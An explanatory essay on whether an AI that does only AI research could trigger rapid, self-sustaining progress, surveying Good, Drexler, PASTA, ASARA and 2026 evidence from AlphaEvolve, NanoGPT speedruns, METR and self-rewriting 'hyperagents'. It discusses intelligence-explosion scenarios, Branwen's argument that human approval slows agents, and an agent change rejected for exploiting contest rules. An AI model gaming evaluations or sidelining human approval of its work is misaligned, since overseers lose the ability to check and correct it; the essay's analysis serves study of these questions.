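# Could an AI that only does AI research still drive rapid progress?

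## What would it mean for an AI to do only AI research?

A narrow research system is an AI, or a set of AIs working together, that does AI research at expert level or better but cannot do most other human work. Nobody has built one. Interest in the idea comes from an argument about machines that design machines, which *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) traces to the mathematician I. J. Good. In 1965, Good imagined a machine that surpasses people at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one such activity, he argued, this machine would design better machines than people can, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

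Good's machine can do all intellectual work, but his argument relies only on its skill at designing machines. Many forecasters tie very fast AI progress to the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that matches skilled humans across nearly all cognitive work. A system that was brilliant at AI research but hopeless at law, teaching or sales would fall well short of AGI. Whether it could still set off rapid progress depends partly on facts about AI research and partly on what people mean by "general" and "rapid progress".

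### How AI systems improve

Today's leading AI models are neural networks, which are huge arrays of numbers that a computer adjusts during training until the network predicts text or completes tasks well. Compute, the processing power of AI chips, determines how much adjusting developers can do. Data is the text, images, code and practice problems the network learns from. Algorithms are the methods, such as the layout of the network and the rule for adjusting its numbers. Developers can buy more compute and collect more data, but they have to discover better algorithms.

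*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) measures the state of algorithms by algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of ability. If a new method reaches the old level with a third of the compute, efficiency has tripled. By the paper's figures, better methods cut the training compute needed to predict text as well as GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5 times a year. The paper also cites estimates of efficiency gains of up to tenfold a year for the whole training process.

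In the simplest version of their model, ability depends on the product A × T, where A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute. Doubling A therefore helps a model as much as doubling T, so an AI that does AI research could improve models by raising A, without any new chips. This equivalence is only approximate, since Gundlach and colleagues, whose work they cite, estimate the yearly gain from better methods at about 2.5 times for the largest models and only 1.5 times for small ones.

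AI research, in the broad sense, is all the work of improving AI systems. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides it into choosing ideas, designing experiments (including writing the code and gathering the data), running them and analysing the results, and includes research on safety as well as ability. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) divides it into engineering, which is writing code, setting up infrastructure and overseeing training, and research, which is deciding what to try and working out what the results mean. How much to count as AI research is a matter of choice. Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) also includes chip design, and the more the definition includes, the less narrow an AI that does all of it would be.

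### What AGI means

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces the term AGI to 1997, when Mark Gubrud used it for systems that could do the work in almost any operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. Later definitions differ in how much they require. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, requires a system able to do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do", a phrase that *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) quotes and criticises. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) sets a lower standard that is easier to measure. It requires the range and skill of a well-educated adult across ten abilities, including reasoning, memory and hearing, each worth 10 per cent of the score. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, scored 57 per cent, with zero for storing long-term memories.

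How AGI relates to AI research depends on how demanding the definition of AGI is. An AGI in Hassabis's sense can do AI research, because some humans can. An AGI in the sense of Hendrycks and colleagues might not be able to, since most well-educated adults could not devise a better way to train a leading model. A machine that could devise one might still fail their tests of rhythm or face recognition. They list "Recursive AI", which carries out the entire cycle of AI research without human input, as a separate concept and note that it can arrive before or after AGI.

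Cunningham quotes two similar definitions. Eth and Davidson define a system that can replace any remote research worker at a leading AI company. *AI 2027* describes a "superhuman AI researcher" that does the best human researcher's job faster, and cheaply enough to run in many copies. Neither definition limits what else the system can do, whereas the narrow research system can do little besides research. This restriction is a thought experiment rather than a forecast, meant to test whether the research would stop without other abilities.

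### Competence, coverage and learning

"General" can describe a single system that is competent at everything, or a set of specialised systems that together cover a field none could cover alone. It can also mean the ability to learn anything new, whatever the learner can do at the start.

Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, would call AI general if a coordinated pool of programs could together do theoretical physics, discuss spacecraft designs and automate the development of the next AI systems. Burnell and colleagues take a compatible approach to measurement, recommending that a system be tested as a whole, with its tools and modules. A narrow research system may therefore be a group of programs, in which one proposes experiments, another writes the code and another monitors the training runs. The group counts as narrow if its programs together can do AI research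 and not much else.

Drexler distinguishes learning from competence. We call a child intelligent because of how well the child learns, and an expert intelligent because of what the expert can already do. The two are hard to separate in people, but he argues that if a drug stopped a brilliant scientist from forming long-term memories, we would still recognise the scientist's intelligence. AI developers routinely separate learning from competence when they train a model and then release a fixed version that works without learning anything further. They can also pool the experience of many copies, train an improved version on it and distribute the new skill as a download.

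An AI that does only AI research has narrow skills, but it might train models that have other skills. For example, it might be unable to keep a company's accounts, and unable to learn through practice because its weights are fixed, yet still train another model that keeps accounts very well. Drexler equates general intelligence with an open-ended ability to develop new capabilities. By that standard, a research system that could produce a competent model for any job would be general, even if it couldn't do those jobs itself. Two people who disagree about whether rapid progress "needs AGI" may only mean different things by "AGI".

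Drexler's separation of learning from competence is less clean for research than for translating a document or playing Go. A research project runs for weeks, and each result changes the next step. The common workaround is to give a fixed model a very long record of the work so far. Hendrycks and colleagues consider this inefficient, and unworkable for tasks that build up days or weeks of context. Good notes or frequent retraining might work instead. Either way, a research system needs some way to carry lessons forward, so it cannot do the job without any learning.

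### Four hard cases

A program that only searches for network designs does part of AI research. It generates candidate designs, trains each one briefly and keeps those that score best. Drexler listed such programs among the AI services already in use in 2019. People still decide what to search for, set up the test and judge whether the winning design is useful. A collection of such tools would become a narrow research system only once it covered the other stages of research too.

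A chess engine is superhuman in a narrow field, but that field isn't AI research. Some engines improve themselves by playing millions of games against their own earlier versions. This makes them better at chess, which doesn't help them design a better training method, so the improvement never feeds back into AI research.

The central case is an AI that is superb at AI research but cannot hold a sales meeting. It fits the definition, but it is less narrow than it sounds, because research requires writing software, handling statistics, reading papers and planning over long stretches. A system with those skills could do a good share of the work in any software company. Cunningham and colleagues model the abilities useful for improving algorithms as separate from all others, but they call this a strong simplification and expect progress in AI research to come with progress in coding and many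 parts of mathematics. The system's abilities would still not extend to nursing, negotiation or most of management. How many other abilities come with skill at research is an empirical question that the definition does not settle.

A general model that its owner uses only for research keeps its other abilities, so it is not a narrow research system. This case matters most in practice, because the research agents of late 2026 are broadly capable models. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which a general-purpose model such as ChatGPT or Claude runs inside an "agent harness", software that breaks a large project into pieces the model can handle. Claude, the same family of models that the public uses for essays and spreadsheets, wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase in May 2026. Nobody can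 tell from Claude's record as a researcher which of its many abilities the research draws on.

Broad models do not yet do all of AI research either. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI models, studied Anthropic's internal data in the autumn of 2026. According to a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR found that AI was speeding up the company's research but could not yet make the most important contributions to training models on its own.

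### Recursive self-improvement

AI improving AI is usually called recursive self-improvement, or RSI, but people define the term differently. In a note on the confusion, METR found that the definitions all involve feedback from what models can do to how models improve. Some people, including Elon Musk and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, apply the term to any such feedback. Others require feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. Anthropic reserves the term for an AI that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), from the research group Forethought, uses the broadest definition, which includes cases where humans still do almost all the work and the gains soon fizzle out. RSI began years ago by Forethought's definition, but as of June 2026 it had not begun by Anthropic's.

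The "self" in "self-improvement" is also misleading, because a research system doesn't have to edit its own files. It can build and test a separate model, then hand the work over to that model, and the improvements still feed back into the research.

Cunningham and colleagues avoid the phrase for these reasons and ask about self-sustaining acceleration, meaning progress in AI ability that keeps speeding up with no growth in outside inputs such as human labour or training compute. Fully automating AI research does not guarantee this, because progress can still slow down if each new idea is much harder to find than the last. They also define "intelligence explosion" mathematically, as ability going to infinity in finite time. Most other writers use the term more loosely to mean years of AI progress happening in months or less.

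### What counts as rapid progress

A narrow research system might bring rapid progress in algorithmic efficiency without rapid progress in capability. Faster efficiency gains are the most likely result, since the system's only job is to find better algorithms. A laboratory can use those gains to build a more capable model or to run more copies of the model it has. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that several recent growth models track efficiency, so they describe an "efficiency explosion", with more AI labour but not necessarily smarter AI.

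Faster progress across all of AI's abilities would also require better algorithms to improve abilities that AI research never exercises. Anthropic's models may be improving unevenly in this way. In November 2026 AP reported METR's estimate that the company was improving its models at "well specified tasks" about twice as fast as a year earlier, in large part because of help from AI. METR cautioned that the doubling might hold only for tasks that a computer can grade, and not for messier work. Those were general models, and a system with only research skills could show a wider gap between the two kinds of task.

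Faster economic or scientific change is further off still, because people have to adopt the new systems and much of the work takes place outside computers. Economists who write about it have very large changes in mind. Among the definitions Cunningham collects, Nordhaus uses "singularity" for economic growth above 20 per cent a year, and Davidson uses "explosive growth" for growth above 30 per cent. Little of this is visible so far. In a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, nine in ten reported that AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years, even though the models had improved greatly in that time. The economists Trammell and Korinek concluded in 2023 that automating research would speed up an economic transformation but might not produce one by itself.

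## Why might skill at AI research alone be enough?

An AI that speeds up AI research has to do what AI researchers do, and their job does not include treating patients or arguing in court. Several writers have built on this observation to argue that rapid progress could begin before AGI. The argument has five premises:

1. AI progress comes from a finite set of research tasks.
2. None of these tasks requires universal competence, meaning skill at everything people do.
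3. AI can do each of these tasks.
4. Automating the tasks speeds up the making of better AI.
5. Better AI automates the tasks further.

If all five are true, progress feeds on itself, and no system along the way needs any skill outside research.

### What has to be true

The premise that AI research is a finite set of tasks means that we could list the kinds of work it involves, such as writing training code or choosing the next experiment. The premise doesn't cover progress that comes from buying more chips. The list also has to stay fairly stable, or the system has to learn new tasks as they appear. For example, many researchers now build practice environments for language-model agents, a job that hardly existed in 2018.

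The argument depends on more than the list's claim that no research task needs universal competence, which is easy to grant because the bar is so high. All the research skills together, including the skill of coordinating the work, must still fall well short of what the rest of human work requires. This doesn't follow from the claim about single tasks. No single job in a hospital needs universal competence either, but a machine that could do all of them would be very general.

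Different programs can do different research tasks, as long as each works well enough at a tolerable cost. But AI has to do all or nearly all of them, because one slow task left to people can hold up the others.

Automation speeds up progress only if a shortage of research labour is holding progress back. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, suggest imagining a tenth as many researchers, or researchers who worked at a tenth of the speed. AI progress would probably slow dramatically. This shows that labour matters now, but not how much more of it would help, since other constraints could still limit progress. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI matches expert researchers at today's running costs, the chips of one leading developer could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands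 such companies now employ.

The last premise requires each better AI to also be better at research. If each new model improved only at writing poetry, the feedback loop would stop after one round. In the model of Cunningham and colleagues, only abilities useful for improving algorithms affect whether algorithmic efficiency keeps accelerating. Engineers have long used a similar feedback loop, designing better computer chips with the help of computers. Chan and colleagues think AI research may differ because AI could take over a growing share of the tasks, so each improvement would speed up more of the work that leads to the next.

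### Good's two machines

Good's argument in his 1965 paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, uses only the machine's skill at design, but the machine's all-round ability guarantees that the process of designing better machines can repeat. Toby Ord points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that Good takes it for granted that the first machine can build a second, which can build a third, and so on. This works if each successor is better at everything, since it is then also better at design. The successors of a narrow designer might be better at something else, so a version of Good's argument without general ability needs the added premise that each new AI is better at AI research.

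Good had required less of the first machine a few years earlier. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), which grew out of a lecture he gave at IBM, he wrote that once a machine is "good enough", at a cost of perhaps $100 million, people can use it to design a better one. An "explosion" would follow, and machines would take over all the problems of science and technology. The first machine would only have to be good enough at design, and broad competence would come later.

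Good's lecture shows that the logic works without an all-round machine, but he probably did not picture a specialist. His subject was artificial brains, and he doubted that any would be really useful until it was close to the critical size for an explosion. He was wrong about that, because AI became useful to millions of people without an explosion.

### Drexler's services

In a 2019 report, Drexler applied the idea to how people actually develop AI. He described AI as a growing collection of services that each do a limited job, such as translation. One of these services is developing new services. He called the full collection Comprehensive AI Services.

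Drexler describes the tasks of AI research as "loosely coupled". One team can develop a training algorithm while another builds a benchmark (a standard test of ability) and a third designs chips. The teams exchange finished work, and none has to master the others' jobs. He concludes that general-purpose agents are a possible product of AI development, not a part of it. He argues that requiring the developer to be a single, tightly integrated agent would only make it harder to build, because putting a complicated process inside one agent does not simplify the process.

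Improvements can still build on each other, because an AI that builds other AIs is itself a product of earlier research. Over time, people shift from writing the software to describing what they want and judging the results. In 2019, Drexler expected fundamental innovations, and decisions about which kinds of design to search through, to depend on human insight for some time. Even so, automating the routine testing of people's ideas could speed up research greatly.

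He also addresses readers who expect an AI to rewrite itself until it surpasses people at everything. He argues that such an AI would have to become good at developing AI before it became good at everything else, so its makers could put it to work on ordinary research first. This is persuasive if the skills do arrive in that order. If the training that makes a model good at research also makes it good at law and medicine in the same month, there would be no period when the best AI researcher was a narrow system.

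Drexler treats the automation of AI research as almost uncontroversial, reasoning that if AI can automate any given set of human tasks, it can automate every task in AI research. This supports the claim that AI can eventually do the research, but not that it can do so before it is general. The hardest research tasks might be among the last that AI learns to do, when it can already do nearly everything else.

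Broad knowledge is different from broad competence. A translation system works better if it has broad knowledge of history, psychology and chemistry, but it uses that knowledge only to translate. A narrow research system could likewise have broad knowledge of the world and be able to do little except research. Evidence that research agents benefit from wide reading would therefore not show that they need broad competence.

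### PASTA and ASARA

In 2021 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, proposed PASTA, a "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement", as an alternative threshold to AGI. PASTA is AI, either one system or many, that can do essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. Karnofsky argued that AI this narrow would be enough to make this century the most important in history.

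PASTA still requires general ability within science, though it doesn't require a single AI that can do everything or the automation of most of the ordinary economy. It covers all of science and engineering, including the design of manufacturing processes, so it is much broader than AI research. Karnofsky imagined separate AIs for writing papers and critiquing blueprints, with "manager" AIs to allocate the work and other AIs to judge it. He also expected some of them to acquire general human abilities, such as learning from textbooks and brainstorming.

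The feedback loop requires only some of PASTA's abilities. Karnofsky says systems that merely matched people at making more PASTA systems could bring about explosive progress. But his definition does not specify how large the speed-up must be, so a system that made science slightly faster could fit it as well as one that made science a hundred times faster.

In 2025, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson used the term ASARA (AI Systems for AI R&D Automation) for systems that can independently handle the whole cycle of AI development, from forming research questions and designing experiments to building, testing and refining new AI systems. These systems need skill only in AI research, not in fields such as biology or manufacturing. Whether they would make progress accelerate depends on r, a measure of whether growth in automated research labour outpaces diminishing returns. *AI Researchers' Views on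 Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an interview study that adopts the term, describes researchers as still divided over whether recursive improvement and intelligence explosions are possible.

### The arrival of general models

Drexler published his report in January 2019, and OpenAI published its GPT-2 paper a month later. Drexler had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services. Developers have instead trained large models on a very wide range of material and then adapted them to particular jobs, largely because this is cheaper.

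Suppose a developer wants to automate 50 research tasks. At a hypothetical price of $100 million per model, training a separate model for each task would cost $5 billion. Training one general model for $2 billion and adapting it to each task for $5 million would cost $2.25 billion in total. Each further task, in research or elsewhere, would add $5 million. At prices like these, the developer would have no financial reason to build a narrow research system.

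Drexler granted much of this when he reviewed his report in 2023. He wrote that language models had shown how one general technology could provide many distinct services, and that general-purpose agents might be easier to build than he had thought. He also accepted that language models significantly, though not decisively, weakened his 2019 argument that packing many functions into one agent would make it needlessly complex.

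He argued that the jobs are still separate. Developers still specialise general models with extra training and instructions, and he thought general ability made specialising them easier. He also noted that the most striking uses of AI in AI development at the time involved language models producing training data for other language models.

The success of general models is strong evidence against Drexler's forecast of what people would build. It is weaker evidence against the claim that research does not need every human ability, because the cheapest way to teach a model research skills may also teach it many skills that research does not require. But general training may instead work well because breadth makes models better at research, and we can't tell from lower costs alone which explanation is right.

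### Tools and agents

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen raises a different objection in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. He expects agents to be both faster and more intelligent than tools. A tool, in his sense, computes an answer and leaves a person to act on it, like a map program that suggests a route, while an agent takes the actions itself.

He argues that needing a person's approval limits speed. If approval takes up half the time of a process, even an infinitely fast AI can only double the speed of that process. The person may also make the results worse. In tournaments that paired people with chess programs, people at first chose most of the moves, but by about 2007 human mistakes increasingly decided the games.

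Agents can also learn more efficiently, because they can choose which examples to study, how long to work on a hard case and how to set up their own training. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, reached professional level by predicting the moves in human games and became superhuman by playing against itself. Branwen adds that an agent can do whatever a tool does, because it can always choose not to act. With enough experience to learn when not to act, the best agent should at least equal the best tool. He accepts that agents are harder to build and can need much more computing power to train.

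Branwen's argument for agents can be right without making general competence necessary, because an agent can be narrow. AlphaGo chooses its own moves but can only play Go. Many of the actions Branwen lists, such as selecting training data and designing networks, are AI research tasks. He gives a good reason to let a research system launch its own experiments, but not to teach it unrelated subjects such as law. Drexler also thought that basic research would need little human guidance, so he and Branwen disagree less about research than about AI that acts in the wider world.

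### Whether the work can be divided

In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), AI safety researcher Richard Ngo argues that many complex tasks do not split into separable parts, which is a harder problem for Drexler. To write his response, Ngo had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, revise it as he went and draw on wide background knowledge. He could not see how one service would hold that understanding while another wrote the response. Research is often similar. A researcher's understanding of why a training run failed affects the code they write, the experiment they run next and whether they give up.

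Ngo accepts that an AI may have parts but doubts that people can specify in advance what each part should do, because systems that learn their own internal organisation tend to outperform those people design by hand. He also notes that people use mostly the same mental faculties for most tasks. If many services need the same faculties, it is more efficient to merge them into one system that can learn new jobs quickly, as humans can, and that system looks like AGI. If the services stay separate, an overseer has to combine them for each new task, which seems to require a broad understanding of the world.

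Drexler returned to coordination in a later essay, *The Reality of Recursive Improvement*, where he writes that coordinating tools is itself a task, so "nothing hinges on the generality of any tool". This shows that no single tool has to do everything, but not how much the coordinator has to understand.

Ngo's overseer combines services to do arbitrary tasks. An overseer of a narrow research system has a smaller job, because it only has to identify the code, experiments and analysis a project needs. A single system trained on research projects from start to finish could also keep track of a whole project without dividing the work, and still be useless outside research.

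Ngo's point about shared abilities is harder to answer. If planning, reasoning and quick learning are useful for research and almost everything else, a system good enough at research may need only a little extra training to do most other jobs. Rapid progress still would not require the system to do those jobs, but AGI might arrive at nearly the same time as the research system. Ngo expected a different gap, with AI services replacing people in most cognitively difficult jobs significantly before anyone built a single superhuman AGI.

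### Which premises need evidence

We can settle two parts of the argument by thinking about what the words mean. No task in AI research requires universal competence, because no single task of any kind does. And the loop needs only research skill to continue, because that skill produces the next system. Whether the set of tasks is finite also depends partly on definitions, such as whether chip design counts as AI research. Only experience can show whether the list keeps growing.

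Whether AI can do all AI research tasks is an empirical question, but it is doing more of them. According to Anthropic figures cited by Chan and colleagues, AI completed 26 per cent of the company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1 per cent in March. The remaining work may be harder. GPT-6, an OpenAI model from 2026, still fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

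It is also an empirical question whether automation speeds up the development of better AI, and whether that AI then contributes enough to the next round of development. Chan and colleagues judge that productivity gains have not yet reached the level needed to trigger an intelligence explosion, but that newer systems are probably approaching it.

The claim with the least direct evidence is that all the skills of AI research together fall well short of general competence. Anthropic's figures cannot settle it because Claude is a general model. A better test would be to train models that lack particular abilities, such as legal reasoning or skill at conversation, and compare their research with that of an otherwise similar general model.

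## How much have specialised tools sped up AI research so far?

The closest evidence so far comes from automated tools built for narrow tasks. Developers have used them for about a decade to design networks, speed up code and tune small training runs. These tools have helped, but the best-known one cut the training time of Google's main model by only about 1 per cent. The largest recent gains have been on practice tasks that a few chips can run in minutes.

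### Searching for network designs

Neural architecture search automates the choice of a network's layout. In 2016 Barret Zoph and Quoc Le at Google used it to find a network that sorts small photographs into ten categories, such as dogs and trucks. Their system repeated four steps:

1. A small network called the controller writes out a design as a list of choices, such as the size of the filters in each layer.
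2. The system builds a network to that design and trains it.
3. It scores the trained network on photographs held back from training.
4. It adjusts the controller so that designs like the high-scoring ones become more likely.

The search trained 12,800 networks, on 800 graphics chips at once. The best of them misclassified 3.65 per cent of the test photographs, 0.09 percentage points less than the best earlier network of a similar kind. Two years later Hieu Pham and colleagues cut the search to less than a day on a single chip by letting candidate designs share trained weights instead of training each one from scratch.

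The controller could only choose from a menu of options that people had written, and much of its success came from the quality of that menu. In 2019 Liam Li and Ameet Talwalkar found that picking designs at random from such menus did about as well as a leading search method. Some designs found by these searches stayed in use, including the EfficientNet family of image networks. But people designed the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models.

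### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, can rewrite any code that its users allow it to change, rather than choosing from a fixed set of options. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares the process to natural selection, with a language model supplying the variation and an automatic evaluator determining what survives.

*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes how AlphaEvolve works. A person first supplies written instructions, a starting program and an evaluator that scores programs. AlphaEvolve then draws earlier programs from its database and uses a language model to modify them. It compiles and scores the new versions, and adds the best working ones to the database. It keeps some variety in the database so that the search does not settle too early on one approach.

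*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) cites two results at Google. AlphaEvolve sped up an important kernel (a small program that does one basic calculation on a chip) by 23 per cent. It also found a better way to schedule jobs in Google's data centres, which recovered 0.7 per cent of the company's worldwide computing power.

Google uses the kernel to train its Gemini models, and Google DeepMind reports that this cut their total training time by 1 per cent. Together with the kernel's own speedup, that figure implies that the kernel took up only about a twentieth of the training time, so even a kernel that ran instantly would have saved only about 5 per cent.

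AlphaEvolve has a narrow purpose, but it runs on Gemini, a general model, so it is not a narrow research system. People also still have to do difficult work to use it. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of experts who used AlphaEvolve for mathematics, describes how they spent many months working out which goals and hidden constraints would lead it to valid solutions.

### Races to train a small model

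The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard of text prediction as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. In an April review, METR (2026) counted 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026 that cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. Early on, contestants adopted the technique of squaring the output of a common function inside the network, which came from an architecture search that Google published in 2021.

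Four of the 77 records credit an AI system alongside a person. METR's reviewer judged all four real improvements but none a deep idea. One system found that the code had been silently ignoring a setting, a bug that people had missed for months. By contrast, human contestants invented Muon, a rule for adjusting a network's weights that cut the time by 21 per cent and that the developers of much larger models, such as Kimi K2, later adopted. Four records are too few to show that AI systems produce shallower ideas than people, and METR found these four similar to recent human entries.

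Others have let agents work on such tasks for days. In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy set an agent to improve NanoChat, his own small language-model project. According to Cunningham and Shetty, it tried about 700 changes in two days and found about 20 that worked together, cutting the time needed to match GPT-2 by roughly 11 per cent.

The company Recursive then entered a system that runs many lines of experiment at once. The best existing NanoChat solution came from a community of several dozen people and hundreds of agents. Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that the system reached Karpathy's original result about 1.3 times faster than that solution. On the more heavily optimised NanoGPT speedrun, the system cut the record by only just under 3 per cent, from 79.7 to 77.5 seconds.

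A separate NanoGPT track counts training steps instead of seconds and lets contestants change little beyond the optimiser, the method that adjusts the weights. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two agents that made about 10,000 training runs on this track over two weeks. The better one reached the target in 2,930 steps, compared with a human baseline of 2,990. Staff intervened about 100 times, and the agents relied on methods that human contestants kept publishing. When Prime Intellect required every idea to be new, the agents made no progress.

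Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* reports a larger trial in August 2026, for which the company removed internet access. It made 153 runs with 18 models, and some runs lasted more than a week. The models started from a baseline of 3,290 steps, and the human record was then 2,600. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 got down to 2,726 steps, closing 82 per cent of the gap. Claude Opus 5 closed 54 per cent and the older Claude Opus 4.8 closed 39 per cent. These results are the best of several attempts, and two attempts by the same model could end up about 50 steps apart after a day.

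None of the 153 runs produced a fundamentally new method. Most models found similar ideas, and the better ones tested them more carefully, for example by retrying a rejected idea after the rest of the recipe had changed. An agent can evidently get most of the way to a human record by combining known techniques well.

These contests use models with 124 million adjustable numbers, about a thousandth the size of many leading models. Muon, a method from the contests, can work at much larger scale, but METR cautions that other tricks may not. The contests also have a single clear score, which much of AI research lacks.

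### What a research budget buys

A list of records shows which ideas worked but not what they cost. In July 2026, METR (2026) proposed a measure that includes cost, called the expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which an agent working alone and a person make equal progress on the same problem. The agent makes more progress than the person only on budgets smaller than this.

METR first estimated how long people take to improve the NanoGPT speedrun record. Two leading contestants recalled spending 142 hours on six records that together brought a 9.8 per cent improvement. From this and an AI model's estimates of the work behind other records, METR settled on about 16 hours for each 1 per cent improvement, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

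METR then started six models from the March 2026 record, spending up to $10,000 per run on chips and model fees over five days. It retested the solutions repeatedly, because a lucky run can look like progress. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to have made no progress, so their horizon was zero. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with a real gain of about 1.5 per cent and a horizon of $3,300. METR estimates that a person would gain about 1.3 per cent with $3,300 and 4 per cent with $10,000.

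The speedrun's maintainer would have accepted changes worth only about 60 per cent of Opus 4.8's gain. He rejected one change that stopped training as soon as the score reached the target, because it exploited the contest's rules more than it improved the training. METR concluded that agents working alone have had minimal effect on NanoGPT progress so far.

The dollar figures are rough. If people could find a 1 per cent improvement for $1,000, Opus 4.8's horizon would fall to $120, and if it cost them $10,000, the horizon would rise to $14,400. METR did not test Claude Fable 5, which closed twice as much of the gap as Opus 4.8 in Prime Intellect's trial, so the best models probably have longer horizons. The measure also leaves out people working with agents, who may do better than people or agents alone.

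### Improving the improver

In all these projects, people designed the procedure that searches for improvements. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lets the system control part of that procedure. It builds on the Darwin Gödel Machine, an earlier coding agent that rewrites its own code, tests the new versions and keeps an archive of them to build on. Getting better at coding also makes such an agent better at rewriting itself, whereas getting better at reviewing papers does not.

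A hyperagent is a single program that contains two agents. The task agent does the job, and the meta agent rewrites the program, including its own instructions. The system can therefore improve how it makes improvements, even when the job doesn't involve coding.

The Decoder's *Meta's hyperagents improve at tasks and improve at improving* gives the scores from the first version of the paper, on scales from 0 to 1. On a coding test, the hyperagent system's score rose from 0.084 to 0.267, about the same as the Darwin Gödel Machine's. At predicting whether a conference would accept a paper, its score rose from 0 to 0.71, compared with 0.63 for an established system that does not change itself. Hyperagents that had practised on paper review and robotics were also good at improving a program that grades mathematics solutions, while agents from the original Darwin Gödel Machine did not improve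 it.

This is evidence that skill at making improvements can carry over from one job to another. But the language model inside each hyperagent stays frozen, and the system improves only the program around it, by adding a memory or a log of past results. Zhang and colleagues write that their results do not yet establish self-accelerating improvement.

### Why gains may come in bursts

Even a tool that keeps getting better at its own part of the work may soon stop speeding up the whole. Cunningham and colleagues show why with a model in which training depends on two algorithms and AI can improve only the second. If both are necessary and their computing costs add up, overall efficiency A follows from the efficiencies of the two parts, A1 and A2:

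1/A = 1/A1 + 1/A2

Suppose that A1 stays at 1 while AI raises A2 from 1 to 100.

| A2 | Total cost (1/A) | Overall efficiency (A) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1.50 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 1.10 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 1.01 | 0.99 |

Making the second algorithm (A2) 100 times as efficient does not quite double the efficiency of the whole process (A). Most of the benefit comes early. A 1 per cent improvement in A2 raises A by about 0.5 per cent at the start, but by only about 0.01 per cent at the end. Cunningham and colleagues call such a temporary acceleration a "growth spurt". It stalls unless AI also starts to improve the first algorithm.

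Some algorithms also have a limit on how much they can improve. A kernel that already runs at 50 per cent of the chip's maximum efficiency can at most double in speed, however good the tool that rewrites it. Other algorithms have improved by factors of hundreds or more and may still improve much further.

Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking a result takes little compute, such as in making finished models run faster. They expect it to help less with network architectures, where a convincing test may require a large training run. AI could still produce repeated spurts of progress if it keeps moving to new parts of the research. Whether these spurts could add up to self-sustaining acceleration depends on the strength of the whole feedback loop, including the parts that people and scarce chips still limit.

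### Picking the low apples

Cunningham and Shetty offer a second reason for bursts, which applies even within a single algorithm. They compare possible improvements to apples on a tree. A robot picks quickly and cheaply but reaches only the lower branches, while people pick slowly and can reach them all. In their model, the share of apples still on the tree is

λ × e^−(h + a) + (1 − λ) × e^−h

Here λ is the share of apples within the robots' reach, h is people's effort multiplied by how fast they find apples, and a is the same product for robots. Only the first term includes a, because robots can't help find the apples above their reach.

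Suppose 40 per cent of the apples are within the robot's reach and nobody has picked any. A run with a = 2 collects about 35 per cent of all the apples. A second run of the same length adds less than 5 per cent, and further runs can never take the total past 40 per cent. This is why an agent that does a week's worth of human work in one run cannot do two weeks' worth in two. Cunningham and Shetty estimate that agents in March 2026 could get as far on a well-studied problem as a professional would in between a week and a month.

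A laboratory with an AI that can make only the easier discoveries should use it first, then switch to human researchers once those discoveries run low. Each new version of the AI would be able to make harder discoveries, bringing another jump in progress. Many earlier models of AI research instead predict a lasting increase in speed, because they represent AI as either making every researcher more productive or fully replacing a researcher.

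The 2026 trials fit the apple-picking model fairly well. In METR's runs, the older models soon stopped improving, while the newer ones kept finding gains, although each gain cost about twice as much as the last. At Prime Intellect, newer Claude models got closer to the human record than their predecessor did. But the apple-picking model assumes a fixed stock of apples, and Cunningham and Shetty acknowledge that human discoveries also create new openings for agents. Those openings, together with frequent model releases, could blur the jumps into a smooth rise.

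For agents to keep improving without people, each generation has to find enough improvements to raise the next one's reach by more than its own reach rose. Whether this happens depends on how many undiscovered improvements lie just beyond the agents' current reach. The speedruns cannot show whether it would, because they produce a better recipe for a small model, not a better agent.

### Tools that do part of the job

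Architecture search shows that a program with no general competence can contribute usefully to AI research. Its controller could only fill in a list of design choices. But people did the rest of the work, so its success does not show that a collection of such programs could do all the research.

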